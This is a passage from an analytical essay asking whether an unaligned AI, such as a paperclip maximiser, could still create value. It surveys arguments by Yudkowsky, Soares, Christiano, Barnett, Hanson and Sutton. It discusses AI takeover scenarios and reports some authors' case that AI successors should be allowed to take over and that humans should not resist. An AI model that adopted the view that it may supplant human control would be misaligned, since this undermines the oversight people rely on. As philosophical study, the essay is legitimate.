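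The amount of benefit would also depend on how much of the world was doing the thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some deep kind of reflection might be naturally conscious, but they doubt that an AI making tiny titanium cubes would need to devote most of its matter and energy to it. A drill or a furnace can run on a simple controller. A strict paperclip maximiser would also turn as much matter as it could into paperclips, including its workers once scrapping them would yield more paperclips than keeping them. Even if every planner and engineer had a wonderful life, those lives might take up only a small part of the galaxy and of its history.

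### What the work would be like

Arun bases his hopes for a paperclip world on how hard it would be to make the paperclips. The world would need extraordinary amounts of steel, and therefore better ways to extract and refine ore, missions to other planets, the energy to power them, and enough intelligence to coordinate it all. He thinks its inhabitants might wonder whether there is accessible iron beyond the solar system, or whether they could economically fuse lighter elements into iron, as stars do. Creative thought might depend on play and art, so the world could contain those too.

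He compares this with evolution, which in effect selected only for reproduction. In those narrow terms, people are elaborate machines for copying DNA, yet the process also produced consciousness, friendship and music.

The comparison with natural selection is encouraging only if the goal stops fully controlling what the AI does. Natural selection allowed music to develop because it didn't make people care only about having descendants. A paperclip maximiser always takes the action it calculates will lead to the most paperclips. If animals had pursued descendants in the same way, they would have kept singing only as long as it helped them have more descendants.

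Arun's own account of how such a world might develop supports this reading. In his scenario, no central authority enforces the goal, so a machine that put slightly more effort into copying itself and slightly less into making paperclips would leave more copies. So would a machine that saved material by making smaller paperclips. Eventually the machines might make paperclips only out of inherited habit, or not at all. Their world could contain partnerships, communities, tribes and hatred, but it would no longer be devoted to paperclips, and we would also have to ask what had replaced them through competition.

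Arun expects a world with a central controller to resemble a single organism, whose parts cooperate as selflessly as the cells of a body. Some parts would still go wrong, as cells do when they become cancerous, and a few might survive because removing them would take more resources than tolerating them. He imagines a small ecosystem of these rogue machines living in or around the larger system. This seems possible, but the controller would tolerate them only as long as they used very few resources. If they are the main source of value in the galaxy, the total amount of value must be small.

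A controller would, however, want science, because finding things out is useful for almost any ambitious goal. We therefore have good reason to expect investigation, perhaps a great deal of it, but much weaker reason to expect anyone to enjoy it. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare curiosity with a chess player's determination to win. A chess program searches for good moves without the determination that people need to play well. An AI could likewise notice a surprising result, form hypotheses and test them without feeling fascinated.

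### When curiosity stops paying

We can work out how long a paperclip maximiser would go on doing research. Suppose it has $R$ units of resources left, each of which makes one paperclip. A research project would use 1,000 units and has a 1% chance of raising output by 0.1%. Ignoring the tiny gain lost on the 1,000 units themselves, the project is worth doing only if

$$0.01 \times 0.001 \times R > 1{,}000,$$

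which means that $R$ must be more than 100 million.

While the AI still had a galaxy to convert, it would fund this project and many less promising ones. This supports Arun's argument, since research could continue long after the easy discoveries. But the AI would drop the project once fewer than 100 million units remained, so the project would never take up more than 0.001% of the remaining resources. Each discovery also has to be made only once, because the AI can send the result to every factory.

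Research would end sooner if there were nothing useful left to find. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding argues that technology will probably reach some fundamental limits, even if we are currently wrong about where they lie. A maximiser close to those limits would have very little to gain from further experiments. Some mathematical problems would remain unsolved, since no general method can solve them all, but the AI would need to solve only those whose answers affect the number of paperclips.

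Games provide some evidence about what near-perfect skill looks like. Computers have worked out the best move in every chess position with only a few pieces left. Strong players often can't explain these moves by any strategy they know, and the moves contain little of what people find beautiful in chess. When programs search for the fastest way through a video game, the answer is often to stand in one place, twitch for a while and trigger a fault that ends the game. Working out such a trick can be fascinating, but only once, and a paperclip factory would then repeat it trillions of times. Chess and video games have fixed rules, though, so the universe may hold more surprises. Having to compete or bargain with other civilisations could also keep a maximiser inventive.

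*Varieties of Doom*, an online essay on several ways AI could go badly, is more optimistic, putting the chance that our AI successors would get bored at 90%. Models that predict text tend to get stuck repeating themselves, which may be what happened in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's management games, so a useful agent needs something to interrupt such loops. The essay suggests that human boredom is largely such a mechanism, working over several timescales.

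A maximiser's workers would need some way to escape from loops, but it might not involve any feeling. Programmers already reduce repetition in language models with a setting that lowers the probability of recently used words, and nobody thinks that this setting feels anything. Workers that lost interest in making paperclips would also make fewer of them, so a maximiser would design workers that leave unproductive loops and stay in productive ones. This would serve the goal without providing the variety that people want for its own sake.

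The essay then estimates how likely we are to recognise AI successors as valuable. It gives an 80% chance that they are conscious and a 90% chance that there is more than one mind for them to care about. If they want to have fun, it gives a 99% chance that they care about one another. To the 90% for boredom it adds 80% for not simply seizing control of their own reward signal and 90% for continuing to learn. Multiplying these gives

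$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 46\%,$$

which the essay lowers to about a third because its list leaves things out.

The essay also estimates the chance of the classic paperclip scenario, in which nothing of value survives, at about 0.00004%. That figure is far too low even if we accept all its other figures. The essay multiplies the chances that each feature is missing, which gives the chance that all six are missing, assuming they are independent. But for a hedonist, a lack of consciousness alone would be enough to leave nothing of value. The essay gives a 20% chance that the AIs are not conscious, in which case nobody enjoys anything, however much the AIs explore and cooperate. The essay does advise taking its numbers "seriously but not literally", and in the same passage puts the scenario at less than 1%.

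These estimates also concern the systems that current AI development might produce. They are weak evidence about a world run by a strict maximiser, which would keep boredom, learning and care for others only where they led to more paperclips.

### Workers who suffer

If feelings did turn out to be useful for making paperclips, they might not be pleasant. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term "suffering risk", or s-risk, for the possibility of an outcome with far more severe suffering than there has been in the whole history of the Earth. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls s-risks "incidental" when they arise as unintended consequences of pursuing large-scale goals. In a paperclip world they would arise this way, without any need for cruelty.

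Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence might build robots or programs that feel pain. Pain guides animals' behaviour, for example by making them protect an injury, and a wide variety of species have something like it. Its evolution suggests that it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. A superintelligence would probably need worker robots, or separate programs that each do part of its thinking, and it would build them to feel pain if that were the most efficient way to make them do their jobs.

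A superintelligence with a narrow goal could create vast populations of workers that sometimes suffer, and it would have no reason to reduce their suffering unless this improved their work. Empathy might restrain people in a similar position, but Sotala and Gloor point out that humans evolved empathy for reasons that may not apply to a superintelligence that has no equals and needs nobody's goodwill.

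The meat industry is probably the closest existing case. Farmers don't want chickens to suffer, but keeping them in crowded sheds is cheap, and many customers care most about price. Barnett himself observes that when people bring conscious creatures into existence, they most often do so to use them for something else. At least some customers care about the chickens, and some governments restrict how farmers may treat them, but a lone maximiser would face no such customers or governments.

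How much suffering there would be depends on what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could run enormous numbers of them without knowing that they suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, it might be much rarer.

Clever workers may not need pain. A robot that can predict that a fall will break its arm can avoid the fall without being hurt first. Even people who work extremely hard for a goal mostly avoid pain rather than use it to motivate themselves, though fear and stress seem more likely to remain useful to an intelligent mind. By the argument from Deep Blue, the most efficient planners may also feel nothing, in which case a paperclip world would contain neither suffering nor joy. Anyone who relies on Barnett's arguments to expect happy workers should therefore take the possibility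 of miserable ones seriously.

Feelings might guide a worker just as well if they were all pleasant. Suppose a worker's feelings range from −10 when it works badly to 0 when it works well. Shifting the range to 0 to 10 would keep the same gap between how good and bad work feel, so the worker might learn just as fast. If so, a designer who cared about the workers could eliminate their suffering without losing output. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to choose one range over the other.

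How we weigh suffering also affects whether the total is below zero. Sotala and Gloor use a simple scale on which a predominantly happy life counts as 1, a predominantly unhappy one as −1, and never existing as 0. If 60 trillion workers were happy and 40 trillion were miserable, the total would be 20 trillion, and a classical utilitarian would prefer this world to a lifeless galaxy. Someone who gives misery twice as much weight would get −20 trillion and prefer the lifeless galaxy. Some people think no amount of happiness can make up for torture, and they would prefer the lifeless galaxy even if only a few workers suffered that badly.

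### How much by-products could add up to

Christiano thinks that value nobody aims at will be very small. In a comment under his 2018 essay, he considers an AI that wants certain objects to exist for its own reasons, where those objects happen to be conscious and have valuable experiences. He doubts that this would produce a morally significant amount of value, because nobody is trying to make the experiences good.

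Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made a similar argument in reply to Barnett. He expects almost all the value in the future to come from agents who are trying to create it. Such agents could get far more value out of each unit of computing power than machines producing goods would create by accident.

We can see what this claim requires by dividing a world's resources into 100 units. Suppose that 50 units run conscious workers whose lives are mildly good, and that each of these units yields 1 unit of value. One more unit goes to agents who deliberately create the best lives they can, and it yields $v$. The other 49 go into machines and products that feel nothing. The by-products are then worth 50, and the deliberate efforts are worth more only if $v$ exceeds 50. In general, if by-products take up a share $b$ of the resources and deliberate efforts a share $d$,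 the deliberate efforts win when

$$v > \frac{b}{d}.$$

Nobody knows what $v$ is, because scientists have no accepted way to tell whether a machine feels anything, let alone to measure how much good feeling it produces with a given amount of computing power. Greenblatt thinks that if two agents both tried to create good experiences but disagreed about which experiences are best, one could easily do 100 times worse than the other by the other's standards. If so, an agent that created good experiences only by accident could do even worse. But his figure is a guess about agents with different ideals and isn't based on any measurement.

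The size of $v$ depends partly on how workers' minds use their computing power. Suppose that only 10% of it goes into conscious experience, while the rest handles tasks such as metallurgy and navigation, and that the experience is a tenth as good as the best possible. A mind that used all its computing power for the best possible experience would then produce 100 times as much value, so $v$ would be 100. If workers instead devote half their computing power to experiences a quarter as good as the best, $v$ is only 8. Both sets of figures are invented and neither is obviously unreasonable, but only the first puts $v$ above 50.

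The size of $v$ also depends on what we count as good. For a hedonist, tiny minds that feel intense pleasure might make $v$ very large. Yudkowsky and Soares think that filling the galaxies with such minds would be a tragedy compared with the more varied future that could have existed. An objective list theorist might even prefer a worker who makes real discoveries with her friends to these minds, in which case $v$ could be less than 1 for deliberate effort spent creating them. Greenblatt's argument works best when the agents who create value deliberately have roughly the same idea of value as the person doing the calculation.

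He also has reason to think that 50 is too high a threshold, because he expects only a tiny fraction of future computing power to go into economic production, and only part of that to involve anyone whose experience matters. If by-products and deliberate efforts each took 1% of the resources, $v$ would only have to exceed 1.

Barnett replied that he wasn't relying mainly on the lives of workers. People spend much of their income on making themselves happy, he argued, and AIs might do the same. He is right that, to a total utilitarian, an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much value as one that makes somebody else equally happy out of kindness. But happiness would then be the AI's aim, not a by-product. Greenblatt answered that selfish agents have little reason to create additional happy beings, so there would be far fewer of them than the resources could support. Both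 arguments concern AIs that want to feel good, and a strict paperclip maximiser doesn't want that.

In a world run by such a maximiser, the deliberate share is zero, so the world's value depends entirely on by-products. A large $v$ means only that someone else could have used the galaxy much better. If 50 units of workers yield 1 each, the paperclip world is worth 50 more than an empty one. If their lives are instead as bad as we supposed them to be good, it is worth 50 less. In a world with these workers where someone also put one unit into creating good lives, $v$ would have to be 50 for the total to be zero.

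## Goals that are alien but not pointless

A strict paperclip maximiser could create value only by accident. The AIs training produces may be different, since current models seem to have many drives, some of them recognisably human. Such an AI might fill the galaxy with something nobody on Earth would have chosen, and the result could still be worth having. How likely this is depends on what share of strange goals have any value, and Yudkowsky thinks almost none do.

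### The fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use when they revise their morals. He has no objection to a galaxy of beings utterly unlike us, who trade goods he can't imagine and enjoy things he couldn't understand, and he thinks the future will look like that if things go right. If the inheritance fails, he expects a dull future whose loss nobody would mourn.

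Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each have nearly all human values but lack one. The first never gets bored, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. The second wants the feelings that people want but doesn't care what they are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, so nobody in its world enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last mind is possible. He concludes that losing a single part of human values can ruin the whole future, though he claims this only for some parts.

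The conclusion depends on how the parts combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 10 for how pleasant its experiences are, how varied they are and how conscious its inhabitants are. A future with 10 for pleasure, 0 for variety and 10 for consciousness is worth nothing if we multiply the scores, but gets 20 out of 30 if we add them. Anyone who thinks that only experiences matter has to multiply by the consciousness score, because there is no pleasure without consciousness. It is much less clear that variety should be multiplied too.

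We can test this with the mind that never gets bored. Say its favourite experience is worth 1 the first time, and each repetition is worth a fraction $r$ of the one before. However long it carries on, the total can't exceed

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.9, a trillion repetitions are worth only about 10, whereas a trillion different experiences of the same quality would be worth a trillion, so Yudkowsky's verdict looks right. But a hedonist would set $r$ at 1, because the trillionth replay feels as good as the first, and the two futures would be worth the same. The example convinces only people who already think variety matters for its own sake, not just because it prevents boredom.

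A galaxy full of tiny, intensely happy minds is a harder case for Yudkowsky. If each mind feels its pleasure only once, the only repetition is between minds, and we don't usually think one person's joy counts for less because a stranger has felt the same. Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. If so, a hedonistic total utilitarian might consider this close to the best possible galaxy, and even someone who finds it a terrible waste could think it much better than a galaxy of paperclips.

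"Almost nothing of worth" can also mean either very little compared with the best possible future or very little compared with anything we know. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If an AI's use of the galaxy were worth only a thousandth as much as the best use, it would still be worth as much as 100 million star systems used perfectly. A total utilitarian would call this an enormous loss, but far better than extinction.

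Elsewhere, Yudkowsky is more hopeful about minds that inherit nothing from us. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. But he adds that if an alien species independently evolved only these three, we might want to be friends with them. This requires less than inheriting our values in detail, since an AI could have all three qualities and care nothing for our music, jokes or food.

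### Slightly wrong goals

Each of Yudkowsky's three minds has lost a whole component of human values. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's objection that these are very specific ways of being slightly different. An AI that learned human values imperfectly might instead have all the parts in slightly wrong proportions. In 2022 Grace pointed out that programs that learn to draw faces from photographs make small mistakes but don't leave out the nose.

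Yudkowsky has also claimed more generally that if we began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly. This is plausible for an ordinary computer program, which often stops working if we change one character. It is less obviously true of a neural network, since small changes to its settings usually change its behaviour only slightly.

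Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility is what researchers call extremal Goodhart. Two measures can agree well in ordinary cases but diverge in extreme ones, and an AI that searches very hard for the highest score will end up at an extreme.

Whether this happens depends on what the errors are like. Suppose an AI scores possible worlds, and each score is the world's true worth plus an error. True worth follows a bell curve around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and the error follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A world with score $s$ then has an expected true worth of

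$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2}\,s \approx 0.99s.$$

The AI's favourite world will be worth about 25 on average if it looks at 100 worlds, and about 60 if it looks at a billion. Searching more worlds leads to a better outcome even though the AI's goal is slightly wrong.

The AI might also make rare, large mistakes, overrating one world in a million by anywhere from 1,000 to 1,000,000 points. An AI that looked at 100 worlds would then have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a world. One that looked at a billion would find about a thousand, and its favourite would be the one it overrated most. On average, that world would be worth about 0, which is no better than a world picked at random.

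A slightly wrong goal is therefore disastrous if it is hugely wrong in some cases and the AI searches hard enough to find one. Optimisation that does well when no error is huge gains almost nothing when some errors are. Carlsmith accepts that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the two measures diverge, and nobody has measured which kind of error training leaves in a model's values.

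Good futures could be likely even if very few possible futures are good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value available, but points out that hardly any of the ways to shape a piece of metal produce an aeroplane, and aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to make something that flew. This is a reason for optimism about an AI that wants to find out what is good and bring it about, but not about an AI with strange goals that isn't trying to do this.

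### Welcoming aliens is a human value

The people Yudkowsky was answering think of themselves as cosmopolitan and suspect that anyone who fears an alien future is just attached to human habits. In his 2023 essay on cosmopolitan values, Soares agreed with their ideal but disputed that AIs would share it. He would count it as a win if the future were full of artificial minds having fun in ways he struggled to understand.

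In one of his parables, people who have reached the stars meet the Ant Queen's Horde and greet them as brothers. The drones reply that they would most like to murder the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so they offer to trade instead. When the humans ask whether every sentient being doesn't come to respect all the others, the drones say no, that is a human trait.

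Soares argues that a wish for every kind of mind to flourish, though broader than a liking for vanilla ice cream, is just as much a fact about the person who has it. The humans' goodwill towards the queen gives her no reason to return it. If we want an AI to care about strange minds and their strange satisfactions, someone has to instil that concern in it.

A year earlier, Soares had estimated how good the future would be with different minds in charge. He used a scale with seven outcomes:

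- strong utopia
- weak utopia
- a "pretty good" outcome
- a "meh" outcome with conscious beings
- a "meh" outcome without them
- weak dystopia
- strong dystopia

He judges four cases: people helped by an aligned superintelligence, a misaligned AI, people who never build superintelligence, and aliens. He expects a misaligned AI to produce a "valueless wasteland" by default. If humanity somehow never built superintelligence, he gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that people would keep control. He stresses that all these numbers are rough guesses.

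Soares thinks that if we picked an evolved alien species at random and gave it the future it would want after long reflection, the result would be a lot better than an empty universe. He expects sentient sadists to be fairly rare. But he suspects that this future would be worth orders of magnitude less than one that ordinary humans made without superintelligence. One reason is that the aliens might not feel anything. He puts the odds that many advanced species are sentient at 1 to 2 or 1 to 3, and adds a one in four chance that his picture of the matter contains a huge mistake.

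He illustrates this with a time machine that performs random actions and restarts the universe whenever the result isn't full of paperclips. The only history that lasts is one in which everything goes right for paperclips, including the defence of the factories. The machine would seem to outwit every opponent, though it never thinks or feels. Like AIXI, the example shows only that pursuing a goal doesn't by definition involve consciousness.

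Soares expects aliens to have more in common with us than the first superintelligent AIs will, because both aliens and people evolved. But a language model has learned from human writing, much of it sympathetic to strangers and even to aliens. The Ant Queen therefore shows that such indifference is possible, but not that it is likely.

### A loaded example?

In the discussion of Soares's 2023 essay, Christiano wrote that Soares hadn't engaged with what his opponents believe, and mentioned Hanson and the computer scientist Richard Sutton in particular. Christiano then summarised those opponents' position as he understood it. He also wrote that an AI takeover should be strongly avoided.

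On this view, people and AIs will probably want different things, and it would be better from a human perspective if humans decided the future. But we shouldn't make huge sacrifices to ensure that, and we shouldn't keep AIs as slaves forever. We wouldn't want AIs to treat us that way if the positions were reversed. We have also benefited from similar changes, since our ancestors let later generations adopt values that the ancestors would sometimes have disliked.

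The paperclip maximiser seems to refute this view, because nobody wants to step aside for paperclips. Defenders of the view reply that the example works only because it has "wildly unrealistic premises", namely that whatever an AI produces will be sterile and uninteresting. If the paperclip stands for any of the strange and varied things that selection might lead a mind to want, the example no longer shows that the mind's success would be worthless.

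Soares had tried to answer this objection in his parable of an engineer who predicts that an AI won't be monomaniacal. The engineer falls back on the claim that its values won't be simple, which reassures him because he values complexity. The AI then kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The puppets never say the same thing twice, so the shows have the complexity the engineer values. But nobody is watching, since the AI never had feelings and long ago took itself apart to make room for more shows.

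Christiano thought the parable gets its force from the killing and from how silly the AI's values still sound. Another source is Soares's stipulation that the shows have no audience. If the puppets or their maker enjoyed the shows, many people would call the same galaxies strange but not bleak. So the parable suggests that complexity alone isn't enough to give a future value, and the defenders of AI successors are right that a word like "paperclips" can obscure whether anyone enjoys the outcome. Neither side can use examples to establish how often training would produce minds that enjoy what they do.

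### Hanson and Sutton on AI successors

Hanson has argued for over a decade that fear of AI is mostly fear of change. In a 2012 comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”, he quoted a warning that machines might destroy what humans value, but replaced the words for machines with "descendant". The warning still made sense, and he concluded that parents have always worried that their descendants could have more power than they do and different values, and that it hardly matters whether those descendants are machines or living flesh.

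Hanson took this further in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), which calls on people to free their artificial descendants to choose what they become. He writes that human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants", not aliens who compete with us, and that anyone whose instincts favour fighting them is making an evolutionary mistake. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that this confuses basic distinctions. AIs inherit much of human culture but none of our genes, and the instincts that favour children evolved because children carry their parents' genes. In any case, what natural selection favours doesn't tell us what is worth wanting.

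Hanson's comparison with future humans is much stronger. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he suggests that people treat AIs as outsiders partly through prejudice and partly through a fear of change, which is greater where they know less. He made the same point to Grace in a conversation that Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace said that people's instrumental values change a lot, but that core values such as experiencing happiness have changed much less. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. If human values could drift without limit, alien goals could also arise in a future without AI.

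He is right that we should compare a future run by AIs with the one we would otherwise get, not with present values preserved forever. But the two may not carry the same risk. However odd our grandchildren's values become, we can be almost certain that they will have experiences and that most will care about somebody. We don't know either of these things about an AI. The difference would matter less in the very distant future, when people might have redesigned their own minds many times.

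Hanson doesn't think all successors are equally good. In an interview for The Trajectory's series on worthy successors, he worries that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive culture will replace ours. Adaptiveness keeps a civilisation alive, but a world of thriving factories with nobody in it would also be adaptive.

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, holds a more sweeping view. In a 2023 talk on what he calls AI succession, he said that we should prepare for AIs to take over the leading role and not resist it, and asked why anyone would want greater beings to stay subservient. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single body decides for humanity how the world should run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the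 most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power over time. He thinks that AIs or augmented humans will therefore inevitably succeed us, and that we are free to regard them as offspring to be proud of.

The first part of this is a forecast. Even if we accept it, it implies only that we will have successors of some kind, and people may still be able to influence what kind. Sutton compares the task with raising children, where parents can try to pass on good values without planning their children's lives. That comparison assumes that the successors adopt those values. It would be hard to feel the pride he recommends if they wanted only puppet shows.

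### Christiano's good successors

Christiano's position is between those of the optimists and those who think every unaligned AI would waste the universe. In his 2018 essay, he calls an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

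He guessed that good successors might recover 25% of the value we would lose by building an unaligned AI, though he thought more reflection could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. He was gloomier on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that a complete failure to align AI would lose close to 100% of humanity's potential, but not literally all of it, because the result would probably be a little better than a barren Earth.

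Christiano's case for some unaligned AIs begins with the golden rule. He wants to help people who can do nothing for him in return, largely because he would want their help if their positions were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens. If AI turned out to be very hard to align, our relationship with an unaligned AI might be like our relationship with an alien civilisation that happened to arrive later than we did. A good cosmic citizen might then rather hand over control than risk extinction. If the AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as we do, he would find this argument extremely compelling.

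To show that such an AI is at least conceivable, he describes a plan that he admits is implausible. We would simulate a planet like Earth and rerun it until evolution produced an intelligent civilisation. When that civilisation was slightly less advanced than ours, we would show it the real world and hand over control. Its people would live in a computer, where no ecological disaster could wipe them out, and might think about 1,000 times as fast as we do. They would also find it easier to align the AIs they built, because those AIs wouldn't think much faster than they do.

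If every civilisation in the universe did this, they would in effect exchange planets, and Christiano thinks that would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations would accept someone else's planet and keep their own. He therefore proposes to test the simulated people and release them only if they would make the same offer. If only one civilisation in ten passes, the search takes ten times as much computing power. We also have a selfish reason to take part, since we might be in such a simulation ourselves, and our willingness to release others might lead to our own release.

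A commenter doubted that the test could work, because a full simulation would have to include the simulations that the aliens run. A civilisation could therefore fully check only civilisations that use less computing power than its own. It would have to predict how the others would behave, with little understanding of their societies. Christiano replied that we could observe the aliens in many situations, and even recruit some of them to explain the others.

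The plan is useful mainly as an argument that some possible successors would be good. Christiano suspects that moderate changes, such as making the simulated planets 10% smaller than real ones, wouldn't matter. If people from a slightly different Earth would be good successors, there must be a boundary between them and the paperclip maximiser, and he called the question of where it lies perhaps the most valuable in moral philosophy. But today's AIs don't come from simulated evolution. A model that learned from our writing is closer to us than his aliens in some ways and much further in others, so the argument doesn't show which side of the boundary it would fall on.

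Another reader asked whether a good successor is just an AI whose values turn out to match ours, whatever it was trying to do. This is partly right, since Christiano's standard is whether people would endorse the result after thinking about it, and Soares judges alien civilisations the same way. Their disagreement is mostly about how many minds would meet that standard.

Christiano still strongly prefers to build aligned AI, because it keeps our options open. Suppose an aligned AI would lead to a future worth 0.9, and a proposed successor has a 60% chance of producing one worth 1.2 and a 40% chance of producing nothing. Handing over at once is worth 0.72 on average. With an aligned AI, we could first find out which kind of successor it is and hand over only if it is the good kind, which is worth

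$$0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 1.08.$$

He also worries that sympathy will make people decide too early. Developers will be able to train AIs to seem likeable, perhaps better at seeming human than humans are, and anyone who doubted them would look like a moral monster. But an AI's likeability would be very weak evidence of what it would do if it controlled a galaxy.

A more recent essay from Forethought is more favourable to handing over control, but only to AIs that pursue what is good. It argues that the future will probably fall far short of the best by default, so these AIs only have to do better than that. It also suggests a deal in which present values govern the region around us, while the AIs use distant parts of space to create as much value as possible. This would reduce the risk of agreeing for people who are unsure about the AIs' idea of value.

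### Whether other people would pass the same test

*An even deeper atheism* mainly asks whether, if a slightly wrong goal would ruin the future, other people's goals would ruin it too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to repeat one perfect experience forever, or to live in an experience machine. Yudkowsky uses these same preferences as examples of how to lose everything of value. If the friends still held them after long reflection, they would be paperclip maximisers relative to him.

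Larger moral disagreements grow in the same way. Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then end up on opposite sides of the map. Nearly everyone agrees that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But a utilitarian with unlimited power might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might have everyone sing hymns in giant cubes of semi-precious stone. Carlsmith adds that classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, often read the same blogs and think in a similar style. Yet at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians want an empty one.

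Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would make a much better future than one of paperclips, even by the standards of those who disagree with them. If values had to match exactly, he argues, we would reach the absurd conclusion that each of us should trust nobody else with the future. We shouldn't even trust our later selves, since falling in love or reading a book might change us slightly. He doesn't believe this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky.

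One could avoid the conclusion by supposing that people would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay had raised a similar doubt in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, suspecting that a blend of all human moralities could still produce a future that he would find horrifying. One could also suppose that people's selfish and local desires have limits, so that wider concerns would decide what happens to the distant galaxies. But if limited desires make people safe, developers could try to give AIs limited desires too.

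Anyone who would trust another person with a galaxy has to give up the most general form of the fragility thesis, since they accept that some differences in values are harmless even at those stakes. This doesn't make AIs safe, because a stranger with different tastes in art still feels pain and wants company, and an AI might not. But "not exactly what we want" is a poor test for an AI's goals. We would learn more from asking whether the AI cares about beings who can enjoy their lives, and whether it wants them to decide some things for themselves.

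Carlsmith is wary of judging anyone by what they would do with the whole reachable universe. No person has ever had that power, and people with different values have usually managed to share the world because none of them controlled all of it.

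## What follows for the case for alignment

Alignment research aims to prevent AI takeover by building AIs that try to do what people want. If the alternative is a galaxy of paperclips, a total utilitarian has a very strong reason to support that research. That reason is weaker if an unaligned AI would fill the galaxy with contented minds, and Barnett has argued that it might disappear altogether.

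### Barnett's argument

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett relies on four premises:

1. To a total utilitarian, a happy or satisfied being counts the same whether or not it shares human preferences.
2. An AI that wiped out humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own.
3. Unaligned AIs are about as likely as aligned ones to be conscious.
4. Unaligned AIs are about as likely as people to want a universe full of good lives.

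Barnett doesn't claim to have proved the last two. He thinks there are considerations on both sides, so the value of alignment work to a total utilitarian is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral.

The second premise matters because Barnett was answering Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, which argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk above everything else. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave our part of the universe empty, but an AI that did so would put another civilisation in our place. Barnett thinks people who apply Bostrom's argument to AI mistakenly treat these outcomes as the same.

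The third premise draws on the evidence about animals and theories of consciousness examined earlier. For the fourth, Barnett points out that few people are total utilitarians and that many common preferences conflict with the theory. Most people want to keep wild habitats natural, whereas a total utilitarian might prefer to cover them with data centres running happy minds. As far as he knows, no country has tried the drastic measures to raise birth rates that the theory might recommend.

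In another essay, Barnett cites 2019 spending figures in which the median American household put only 3.1% towards voluntary gifts and charity. He expects aligned AIs mainly to make existing people richer, and he expects those people to spend the money mainly on themselves and their families. An AI trained on human writing would be familiar with the idea of creating happy lives, and might lack people's reasons for resisting it.

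Barnett then compares this view with two others:

| Moral view | Value of alignment work | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism about the long term | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral if the delay is for alignment |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly good in nearly every case | Clearly good unless the danger to the species is negligible |
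| Concern for people alive now or soon | Clearly good in nearly every case | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction, or something as bad, is below one in three |

Barnett finds the first and third views the most convincing. He rejects the second because it favours a species over individuals. Somebody who held it might delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to make human extinction one percentage point less likely, even though billions of people would die because of the delay. Barnett therefore supports alignment work for the sake of people alive today, but generally opposes a pause in AI development.

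The one-in-three figure comes from the economist Chad Jones. In his model, such a gamble is worth taking if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, because enormous wealth can then make up for a large risk of death. If there is a limit to how much wealth can improve well-being, only much smaller risks are worth taking, unless AI also extends lives. If someone has 40 years left and could have 200 with AI's help, any gamble with less than an 80% chance of death increases their expected years of life.

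But the same person gains even more if the gamble is safer. Cutting the risk from 30% to 20% adds 20 years on average, which is worth a short delay if the person is likely to survive it. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could be worthwhile if it made AI much safer, though he doubts it would.

### Whose values would get a say

Shah replied, using a toy model, that it would be "pretty wild" if total utilitarian values did better under unaligned AIs, whose values we don't know, than under humans, some of whom are total utilitarians.

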